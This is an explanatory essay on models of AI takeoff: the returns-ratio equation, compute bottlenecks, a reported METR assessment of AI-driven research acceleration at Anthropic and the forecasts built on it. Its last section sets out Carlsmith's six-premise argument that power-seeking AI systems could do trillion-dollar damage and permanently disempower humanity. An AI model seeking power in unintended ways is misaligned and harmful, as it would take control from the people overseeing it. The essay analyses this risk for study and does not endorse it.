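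Yudkowsky set out an argument for each possible range of k. For minds, it may be below one, because many problems in computer science take exponentially more computation for each equal step in performance. It may be about one, because the world economy is already full of clever people reinvesting what they discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially. Or it may be far above one, because evolution didn't need exponentially more time for each advance in our ancestors' brains, and because an AI could redesign its own brain, which people never could. Yudkowsky favoured this last view.

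Christiano argued for a slower takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He expected very powerful AI to arrive years before incredibly powerful AI, and to speed up the economy in between. His proposed test was whether world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky later replied that he expected economic growth of about 5% a year until AI killed everyone.

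Each of these arguments has some force, but it is hard to know how to weigh the history of the brain against the history of the economy. Christiano's test would show which of the two futures had arrived, but not what caused it. Fermi could calculate k because he understood uranium, and Yudkowsky admitted that nobody understands minds nearly so well. Eight years before he attacked Cotra's forecast, Yudkowsky asked people on every side to write down their return curves in a formal model, so that some could be ruled out by checking them against history.

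### One equation and one ratio

The equation most modellers now use comes from a 1995 model of economic growth by the economist Charles Jones:

S' = R × S^(1 − b).

S is software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a fixed amount of computing power yields, and S' is how fast it rises. R is research effort, adjusted for duplicated work, and b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of efficiency, S'/S, is R × S^(−b). If b is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort produces, so effort has to double to keep growth steady. If b is 0.5, effort has to rise by only 41% for each doubling.

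Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort rises with S. Write this as R = S^a, where a is 1 if twice as many researchers get twice as much done, and lower if they get in each other's way. Substituting gives

S' = S^(1 + a − b).

The growth rate is now S^(a − b). If a is larger than b, growth accelerates without limit as efficiency rises. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If a is smaller, growth slows down because each advance provides less than the next one requires.

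So the question is whether a/b is above one, and we can estimate this ratio from past data without knowing a or b separately. While people did the research, their number L and efficiency S both grew at fairly steady rates. The growth rate of efficiency, L^a × S^(−b), can stay constant only if a times the growth rate of L equals b times the growth rate of S. The ratio a/b is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research workforce, or the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of researchers. This returns ratio plays the same role as Yudkowsky's k, and people can try to measure it.

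The table shows what different ratios would mean. For illustration, b is 0.5 and the first doubling after full automation takes three months.

| Returns ratio | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7% longer | 42 months | 125 months |
| 1 | the same | 30 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 7% shorter | 22 months | 34 months |
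| 2 | 29% shorter | 10 months | 10 months |

(The superexponential curve in *AI 2027*, in which each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, has the same form, with a − b equal to 0.15.) Even with a ratio of 0.8, which counts as a fizzle because it is below one, efficiency rises a thousandfold in three and a half years. For someone worried about the next few years, the initial speed therefore matters as much as whether the ratio exceeds one.

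### When computing power runs short

In this equation extra researchers can raise effort indefinitely, but AI researchers also need chips to run experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists limits on computing power and on training data as the things that may slow software progress. To represent the first of these, modellers borrow a formula for how two inputs combine:

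research output = (0.5 L^p + 0.5 C^p)^(1/p).

L is research labour and C is computing power for experiments, and both equal 1 today. The number p sets how easily one can replace the other. At p = 1 they are perfect substitutes. As p approaches zero, the formula becomes the square root of L × C, which economists call Cobb-Douglas. When p is negative, the scarcer input becomes a bottleneck. If C then stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L^p approaches zero and output approaches 0.5^(1/p). This limit is about 100 times today's output when p is −0.15, and twice today's when p is −1.

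| Research labour | p = 0 | p = −0.15 | p = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 3.2x | 2.9x | 1.8x |
| 100 times | 10x | 6.8x | 2.0x |
| 10,000 times | 100x | 23x | 2.0x |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 100x | 2x |

Kwa's note for METR gives −0.15 as the median in the AI Futures Model, with a plausible range that includes zero. Lifland told him that exactly zero was implausible, because unlimited computing power would then produce unlimited progress even with a fixed staff. Kwa chose zero anyway, because he doesn't find enormous speedups from unlimited computing power so implausible and because the balance between labour and computing power shifts by only 10- to 100-fold in the period he models. In the table, −0.15 and 0 give similar results over that range, which supports his second reason, but a value of −1 would make a large difference well before the end of the range.

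The cap also depends on the assumption of equal weights. Kwa gives labour between 12% and 35% of the weight and computing power the rest. With p at −0.15, those weights lower the cap from 100x to somewhere between 2.3x and 18x. Two forecasters could therefore agree on p and still disagree about whether research can speed up twofold or a hundredfold.

This bottleneck also affects the returns ratio, because each extra AI researcher adds less as their number grows on a fixed stock of chips, so a falls. Whenever p is below zero, a must eventually drop below b, and acceleration ends, unless better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make the general point that growth can meet the condition for a while and then stop meeting it, which they call a growth spurt.

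### What people have measured

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate of the returns ratio with estimates by Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, Ho and Whitfill (all 2025), and Erdil and colleagues (2024).

| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
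| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |

Four of the six ranges include values both above and below one. The estimates cover different fields, but estimates for language models alone would still conflict, because people disagree about how fast software has improved. The number of staff at the leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. The next table divides five measures of progress by that growth in staff. Four of them are the inputs Tadepalli pooled, and the fifth, the tenfold figure, is one of several estimates Cunningham and colleagues list.

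| What the measure covers | Improvement a year | Implied returns ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All software improvements to language models | 10x | 2.7 |
| Computation to run open models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2x | 1.4 |
| Computation to train language models to a fixed level | 2.7x | 1.2 |
| Computation to train image classifiers to a fixed level | 2.5x | 1.1 |
| Training improvements that work at any scale | 1.1x | 0.1 |

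The last row comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. They attributed most of the progress from 2012 to 2023 to changes that help more as training runs get larger. Changes that helped equally at every scale added up to a gain of only 2.6x over those eleven years. An intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips might be limited to gains like these, in which case it would stop immediately.

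Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress has depended on scale and see two possible explanations. Algorithms that depend on scale may be the only kind available, in which case automated researchers with no new chips would soon run out of useful discoveries. Or researchers may have found such algorithms because their employers kept buying more chips, and would otherwise have looked for other kinds. Computing power grew throughout the period, so it is hard to tell from the record which explanation is right.

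The size of the research effort is also uncertain. Tadepalli counts staff, while Cunningham and colleagues want to weight staff, experiments and AI labour by what companies spend on each. Companies don't publish these spending shares, so they assume that total effort tripled each year, the same rate as efficiency, and get a ratio of one. That estimate may already be out of date, because OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months.

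There is even less evidence on p. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips. Cunningham and colleagues, a team that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They would like companies to randomly vary how much labour and computing power teams get, but accept that this is expensive. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

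The same team also checked whether AI progress is sustaining its own acceleration yet. They multiplied the returns ratio by the effect of better algorithms on AI's abilities and the effect of those abilities on research productivity. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the product exceeds one if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Even if AI's help to engineers grew over those 16 points from nothing to the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, the gain was only 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have taken a speedup of nearly twelvefold.

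They conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger. But this depends on their returns ratio of one. With Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models, the threshold falls to about 8%, and the same data pass. (The fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they may still be right.)

Tadepalli thinks that a single returns ratio isn't enough to judge whether an intelligence explosion is possible. In the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students can replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from its efficiency at those tasks, and shows that an explosion needs a returns ratio above one for each. If only efficiency improves, the people doing the remaining tasks limit progress. If only the share of tasks grows, the same chips are spread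 over more tasks, so each gets less computing power. The ratio for the share of tasks, estimated from METR's time horizons, is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. The ratio for efficiency is 1.07, which makes efficiency the more likely bottleneck.

Both ratios exceed one in 49% of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulation runs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, and the simulation is more useful for showing what to measure. Knowing efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a run explodes, while knowing all five other inputs exactly would remove 24%. No run in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress explodes, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. This is a good example of what modellers say models are for, although the six inputs don't include computing power for experiments.

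### What each model represents

Davidson's compute-centric model, which Crox updated, covers the approach to full automation as well as what follows. It divides software and hardware research into many tasks, which AI takes over as effective compute grows. Its main result, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, is that AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Scott Alexander compares this to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. People had often used "slow takeoff" to mean both smooth and leisurely. Davidson's model shows that takeoff can be smooth and still be over in a few years, so Christiano could be right that takeoff would be smooth and Yudkowsky could be right that there would be little time to react.

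Epoch AI's GATE has a similar research loop and also models the wider economy, where AI's output feeds back into AI progress. But both models rely on Cotra's method, which uses the brain to estimate how much computation AGI needs.

Davidson and Houlden ask the narrower question of whether better software could sustain an explosion without new chips once AI does all the research. Their model needs no date for AGI, but it leaves out growth in computing power. The AI Futures Project also objects that the model mainly tracks how much computing power AI needs to reach a given level of performance, whereas the project expects an explosion to come mostly from better research taste. In the project's model, the doublings can speed up through taste alone if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. This condition again compares a with b, except that the rate at which taste improves replaces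 a.

But chips don't have to stay fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research in which progress in one helps the others and higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if these feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and only 5% of research elsewhere leads within six years to a singularity, meaning that output becomes infinite in the model. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The two chip loops take longer to get going, but they relieve the chip shortage that could stop the software loop.

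The models can also represent the future that Yudkowsky described to Christiano, in which the economy barely notices AI until it is too late. Cunningham and colleagues separate the abilities that help with AI research from those that raise economic output, and the condition for acceleration depends only on the first group. AI might improve explosively at optimising algorithms, where it is easy to check whether a change worked, while the rest of the economy grows at its usual pace. So Yudkowsky and Christiano could agree that the returns ratio is above one and still disagree about how closely the two groups of abilities move together, which the ratio doesn't capture.

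### Does the growth have to reach infinity?

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines the equation itself and does not estimate its parameters. When a exceeds b, efficiency reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, but he wanted to know where the infinity comes from. It comes partly from the choice of a power of S. If S' equals S × log S instead, S grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity.

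The other part is that the equation has no delays, but in reality someone has to design and train an AI before it can help with the next one. Each trip around this loop takes some time, which Ord calls the generation time. Suppose S starts at 1, and each trip takes three months and adds S² to S. Efficiency then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million after 15 months. The growth is extremely fast but always finite. The version without delays, S' = S², reaches infinity after three months, when the version with steps has only doubled. Ord proves that growth through such a loop can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite period.

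He thinks that is highly unlikely. Redesigning the software tools around a model may take seconds, but those gains probably run out soon if the model stays the same. Better pretraining takes months, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. He finds it plausible that growth will speed up as machines replace people in the loop, settle into a much faster exponential, and level off at some limit. Genewein and colleagues also call sustained growth towards a singularity a strong assumption, and expect friction to make the curve S-shaped.

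Ord's argument weakens the claim that a single ratio determines whether growth explodes. The outcome depends on the whole course of the curve, so today's ratio can't confirm or rule out an explosion, though a ratio above one is evidence for it. He suggests that companies report their generation times, which the standard equation doesn't include. His result isn't very reassuring about safety, because even if AI made research only ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

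### Equations from economies run by people

The obvious objection is that Jones studied economies in which people did the research. Some of the models' numbers come from such economies too. According to Tadepalli, Davidson's model and GATE set their values for substitution between tasks using estimates of how machines have replaced labour across whole economies. Yudkowsky raised the underlying problem in 2013. Farming, science and computers all brought gains without anyone being able to enlarge a brain or speed up its neurons, so that history may be weak evidence about a researcher that can improve itself.

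The objection also works in the other direction, since the equation may overrate AI by treating a thousand mediocre researchers as equal to one brilliant one. Cunningham and colleagues openly assume that people, AI researchers and experiments can be combined into a single measure of effort, which lets them use data on people to predict what AI will do. They think it is far from obvious how these inputs combine, because that depends on how AI differs from people and on how much extra intelligence is worth in research, and nobody understands either well.

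Modellers can reply, partly convincingly, that the best estimates of the returns ratio come from AI research itself, not from farms or factories, and that measuring how much a small improvement in AI speeds up research doesn't require a full theory of intelligence. They can also reply that critics can put their objections into the models, as Tadepalli did with the point about Radford and Ord did with delays. Some runs that pass the test for efficiency fail Tadepalli's new one. In a model that covers many fields of science, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) makes the value of intelligence depend on the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are.

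This is a better reason to use equations than to trust the numbers in them. People did nearly all of the AI research behind the published ratios, and no data exist on how much a researcher with better judgement than any human would add. Ord notes that the usual models describe an explosion in efficiency, not intelligence, which makes them something of a lower bound, since an AI could also work on becoming smarter. Tadepalli's model treats superhuman skill at a task only as greater efficiency at that task, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste. Yudkowsky's argument from the evolution of the brain was about minds smarter than ours, and none of the measured growth rates tests it.

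## Does faster AI research show that superintelligence is near?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026 after eleven weeks at the company, gives some evidence from inside a leading AI company of what happens when AI does a large share of AI research. By 10 November, the AI Futures Project had put METR's estimate into its model. All the project's authors now thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that can do all of a company's AI research without people, would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI, which at least matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028.

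Tadepalli (2026) replied on 22 November in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. Tadepalli reads the second forecast as a prediction of superintelligence and thinks METR's findings are hardly relevant to it.

### What METR measured

According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, studied training compute, staffing, employee surveys, and benchmark results for released and unreleased models. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which combines many benchmark scores into one number.

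*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's estimate that this index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the estimated rate, Anthropic makes almost as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace.

Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, either because Anthropic's own data understates how fast its earlier progress was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR settled on "around twice" for well-specified tasks but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

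Once METR adds unreleased internal models, the data no longer fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with the same pace before and after it. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read that way.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, and researchers at Anthropic told METR only of "signs of life" there.

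Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. So the 80% is the judgement of a few well-informed people, and readers have to decide how far to trust them. (One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.)

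### From METR's estimate to a forecast for 2027

To use the finding, the AI Futures Project had to estimate how much of the speed-up AI caused, and it arrived at 1.7x. The simplest calculation that gives this figure starts from METR's 1.9x, an increase of 0.9 over the old pace, and attributes 80% of that increase to AI. This comes to 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The table repeats the calculation for other values that METR considers possible.

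| Total speed-up | AI causes 80% of it | AI causes half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.24x | 1.15x |
| 1.4x | 1.32x | 1.2x |
| 1.9x | 1.72x | 1.45x |
| 3x | 2.6x | 2x |

The low end of the range is unsurprising, since Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. METR's central estimate is very surprising. Even with Kokotajlo's August settings, the fastest of the three sets, the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7x or more by November. Lifland and colleagues calculate that 1.7x puts AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, they had judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

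They then kept the model's equations and parameter ranges, ran the simulation many times, and threw away every run in which AI's speed-up in November 2026 didn't match the new estimate. In 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's August settings, fewer than 400 would have reached 1.7x. The surviving runs have parameter values that make AI research speed up early, and these values also determine what happens next. Half of these runs reach a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027.

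Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the rising gain in uplift per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
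| A toy model by Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| The full model, filtered for 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first three leave out any further speed-up from automation, so the authors consider them conservative in that respect, though they acknowledge that the self-reports may be too high. The filtered date is the earliest partly because the runs that pass the filter tend to be rising steeply. When the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the remaining runs had grown more slowly, and the date moved later.

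All this changed the forecasts a great deal. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median for Automated Coder, an earlier milestone, was January 2030. By November, Lifland expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, at least two years before he had expected an Automated Coder. Both sets of forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

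The model's supporters can fairly count the speed of this revision in its favour. Because Kokotajlo's settings implied a specific probability for November, everyone could see that the new estimate was far outside what he had expected, and the group could work out the consequences in five days. People without a model disagreed even about whether this was news, and Mowshowitz, who already thought progress was speeding up, changed his mind only a little.

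But filtering assumes that the model has the right form and that only its parameters were uncertain. If a run reaches 1.7x for the wrong reason, its later course isn't a reliable guide. Lifland and colleagues considered both wrong parameter values and missing mechanisms as possible causes of their error, but couldn't reach strong conclusions. At least in the first few days, the forecast's obvious failure didn't let them find the faulty assumption, though modellers often say that failed forecasts make this possible.

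### Were the researchers ten times as fast?

Much also depends on whether AI's help could have had such a large effect. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be if AI had doubled the overall pace. She didn't take part in her employer's assessment or see the redacted evidence.

If training compute grows at its usual rate, the entire speed-up has to come from better algorithms. If algorithms normally account for half of the growth in effective compute, they must improve three times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. If they normally account for two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for error and uses a range of two to three times.

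If labour and experiments matter equally, research output rises only with the square root of labour, so multiplying output by two to three takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and the company can't hire faster to compensate. Cotra therefore estimates that roughly 10x today's labour is needed, though she calls this very uncertain. She compares it to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside.

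*My picture of the present in AI* makes the same kind of calculation in the other direction, from an earlier and much smaller estimate. It starts with engineers working 1.6 times as fast and finds that overall progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall speedup is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress.

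Cotra notes that her 10x is close to the figure of about 12x that Anthropic's staff report. But those reports come from informal Slack polls answered with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence.

Tadepalli at first accepted this kind of reasoning. An earlier explainer, which largely confirmed METR's findings, showed that a 7x speed-up for each researcher was enough for AI to raise overall progress about 1.6-fold. Tadepalli later worked out what 7x would mean in practice and no longer believed it. If the 7x figure were right, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, to giving up its best AI models.

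The figure for researchers fits a rule that research speed rises with the square root of headcount, because extra people duplicate work and have to coordinate. Under this rule, going seven times as fast would take 49 times as many people, so a company with the AI could lose 98% of its staff and still do research as fast as it did without the AI.

OpenAI has asked its researchers about similar trade-offs. It estimates that the median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under the same square-root rule, a team with 60% of its people works at 77% of its former speed, so the AI must be making each person about 1.3 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that this would raise overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

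This comparison probably understates AI's contribution, because the question doesn't count the help researchers already got from GPT-5.2. OpenAI's staff may also get less from their AI than Anthropic's do. Tadepalli accepts that the true effect is higher than the survey implies, but doesn't think it is much higher. Cotra, however, is willing to accept the strange consequences. She thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved the same speed-up however many people it hired.

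Tadepalli's other explanation for the acceleration is faster growth in experimental compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but its public findings don't rule out this explanation. If experimental compute grew at twice its trend rate, a model of Greenblatt's implies that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, with no change in AI's help. Anthropic would have had good reason to increase experimental compute, because researchers can each make good use of more experiments when AI makes them more productive. Tadepalli expects experimental compute to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI's help to researchers does.

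Multiplying this 1.24 by the 1.10 to 1.12 from OpenAI's survey gives slightly under 1.4. That is close to METR's figure for all developers but well below its main estimate of 1.9. To explain the main estimate, Tadepalli needs a larger effect from one source or the other.

It is also unclear what counts as AI causing a speed-up. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still part of the cause. But the difference between AI's help and extra chips matters for a forecast, because AI's help can grow with every new model, while a company can move chips from other work to experiments only until it runs short of them. METR may have seen data that would settle the issue, but if so, Anthropic redacted them.

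Tadepalli's last piece of evidence is that Google DeepMind's new Gemini models have closed much of the gap with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose public models were far ahead six months earlier. DeepMind did this even though its published results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. If help from AI decided who was ahead, a company with weaker AI shouldn't have been able to catch up. Tadepalli admits that DeepMind may still be behind in unreleased models. DeepMind could also have caught up by spending more, so its progress is fairly weak evidence about what happened inside Anthropic.

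Together, Tadepalli's points show that the public evidence doesn't establish an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7x. METR could still be right, since it relied mostly on evidence that Tadepalli hasn't seen.

### From AI research to everything else

Even if METR is right and AI will do all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027, Tadepalli's most important objection still applies. METR studied how AI affects AI research, not whether an AI that is superhuman at AI research would soon match the best doctors, lawyers and managers. In the AI Futures Model, matching these experts is one more milestone that further AI research reaches, so any evidence that research is speeding up also brings forward the date of top-expert-dominating AI. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually reject this assumption.

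Lifland and colleagues say that the full model lets them forecast "reasonably beyond" the Superhuman AI Researcher because it represents how automation changes the pace of research. That is a reason to trust its forecasts of pace, but it doesn't show that pace is all that matters. Four of the five simpler methods stop at the Superhuman AI Researcher. Davidson's method goes on to superintelligence, about a year away, but only if better software can sustain an intelligence explosion without new chips.

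Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the usual view into three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research and speed it up dramatically, that the resulting AI will quickly surpass the best people at virtually everything, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. METR's findings support part of the first claim. Williams sympathizes with skeptics of the other two but finds none of their arguments decisive. In his view, the best of these arguments show at most that AI will improve more slowly and unevenly than enthusiasts expect.

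The main argument for a quick step to superintelligence is that learning is itself a subject of AI research. An AI better than the best human researchers could look for algorithms that learn a new job from little experience. People can learn this way, so it must be possible. With such an algorithm, developers would not need to prepare separate training for law, medicine or accounting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that a company with a Superhuman AI Researcher can use it to build better AIs, and so quickly get one that can do everything else. He is less confident about the first step, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

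Kokotajlo's idea of updating models on what all their deployed agents learn would help here too. An AI that needs far more experience than a person does could still collect it quickly, because thousands of copies would be working at once.

The opposing argument is that AI research gives unusually fast feedback. An AI that proposes a better training method can run it and get a score, often within hours or days. A doctor may not find out for years whether a treatment was right, and a manager may never find out whether a different decision would have worked better. Much of what experts in these fields know isn't written down, and they learned it through years of practice. A superhuman AI researcher could invent a better way to learn from such experience, but someone would still have to collect it. Hospitals, courts and companies would first have to let AIs take part, and improving the software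 wouldn't make patients recover faster.

Tadepalli thinks this kind of bottleneck is plausible, especially for tasks without clear answers, but hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position. Later in November, METR found that models couldn't design useful evaluations of AI, which offers some support for the bottleneck. The finding is also a problem for the first step, since choosing what to test is part of AI research.

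The two sides disagree about what today's AI lacks. If it lacks a better learning algorithm, faster research will produce one sooner. If it lacks experience that takes time to collect, faster research helps much less. Suppose that ten years of work remain at the old pace, and that research becomes ten times as fast. If all of the work is research, it takes one year. If half of it is collecting data that arrives no faster than before, it takes five and a half years. METR's estimate helps predict how fast the research would go, but not how much of the work is research.

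Some people who had stressed such obstacles have nevertheless moved their forecasts earlier. Patel thought in 2025 that AGI might take a decade or two, but now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz.

The AI Futures Project's own numbers show how large this assumption is. An AI that matched the best experts at virtually everything could presumably do AI research too, so the chance of top-expert-dominating AI in 2027 can't be higher than the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by then. If the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher is 75%, to pick an illustrative value, then a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI implies a 47% to 87% chance that, once AI research is automated, AI will match experts in almost every other field before the year is over. Someone who accepted the 75% and everything METR found, but gave the next step only a 10% chance of happening that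 fast, would forecast a 7.5% chance of top-expert-dominating AI in 2027. Forecasters could use the model to revise the 75% within days of METR's assessment, but they got no new evidence from it for choosing between 10% and 87%.

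## Can the risk of an AI catastrophe be calculated from its parts?

Predicting when superintelligence will arrive doesn't settle whether it would be a disaster. In 2023, as warnings that AI might kill everyone were spreading, the economist Tyler Cowen asked the people making them for a model. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* transcribes remarks in which he says he asked well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model" of how the world would end and couldn't find one, after about 20 years of serious discussion. For COVID and climate change, he says, anyone can look at the models, decide whether they like them, and see how they do against data. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* quotes a passage in which he writes that if the risk is 99%, 80% or even 30%, "some kind of modeled demonstration" of the mechanics must surely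 be possible.

Some people replied that such models exist. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole* names Davidson's model of takeoff, a model by Roodman, and a six-step argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. All three contain a lot of prose, but a reader can change a number in them and see how that affects the conclusion. The post also praises an estimate by Nuño Sempere, who started from how often past technologies caused abrupt change and gave AI a 30% chance of doing so. Of these works, only Carlsmith's argument ends with a probability of catastrophe. Abrupt change isn't necessarily catastrophic, and Davidson's model stops before any harm occurs.

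Others thought Cowen was wrong to ask for a mathematical model. One commenter imagined a forecaster, long before humans existed, trying to predict whether the descendants of chimpanzees would wipe out the ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, a sloth would have won any fight, and no trend suggested that outcome. The forecaster would have needed to think of weapons, and a story about weapons isn't the kind of model Cowen wanted. Another commenter asked whether he would also refuse to listen to defence experts on the chance of a war with China until they produced equations.

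A 2023 column in Advisor Perspectives takes a position close to Cowen's. The columnist thinks any existential risk is very hard to estimate in the abstract and, believing that nobody is going to stop AI, would rather ask how to make it safer.

### Six premises

Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) for Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra had produced her forecast. He defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. He considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would let them do, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

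| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
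| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The numbers are Carlsmith's judgements, and he gives reasons for them. He doubted the second premise a little because collections of narrow systems might do the work instead. He put the third at only 40% because training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and testing should reveal many of the remaining problems. On the fourth, he expected smaller accidents to come first and hoped that people would respond to them. The fifth is a big step from the fourth because $1 trillion in damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far from the disempowerment of everyone.

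Carlsmith rounded the product of the six premises' probabilities to 5% and considered adding one or two percentage points for disasters that don't fit all six. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Modest changes to the probabilities of the premises can produce a revision of that size. The next table shows the effect of changing every probability by the same number of percentage points, with none going above 100%.

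| Change to every premise | Product |
|---|---|
| 20 points lower | 0.4% |
| 10 points lower | 1.6% |
| None | 5.1% |
| 10 points higher | 13% |
| 20 points higher | 26% |

Few people could say with confidence whether a premise like the third deserves 40% or 50%, yet adding ten points to every premise multiplies the product by two and a half. Changes to the low premises matter most, since ten points raise the product by a quarter when added to a premise at 40% but by only an eighth when added to the one at 80%. Raising both of the 40% premises to 60% would alone bring the product to 12%.

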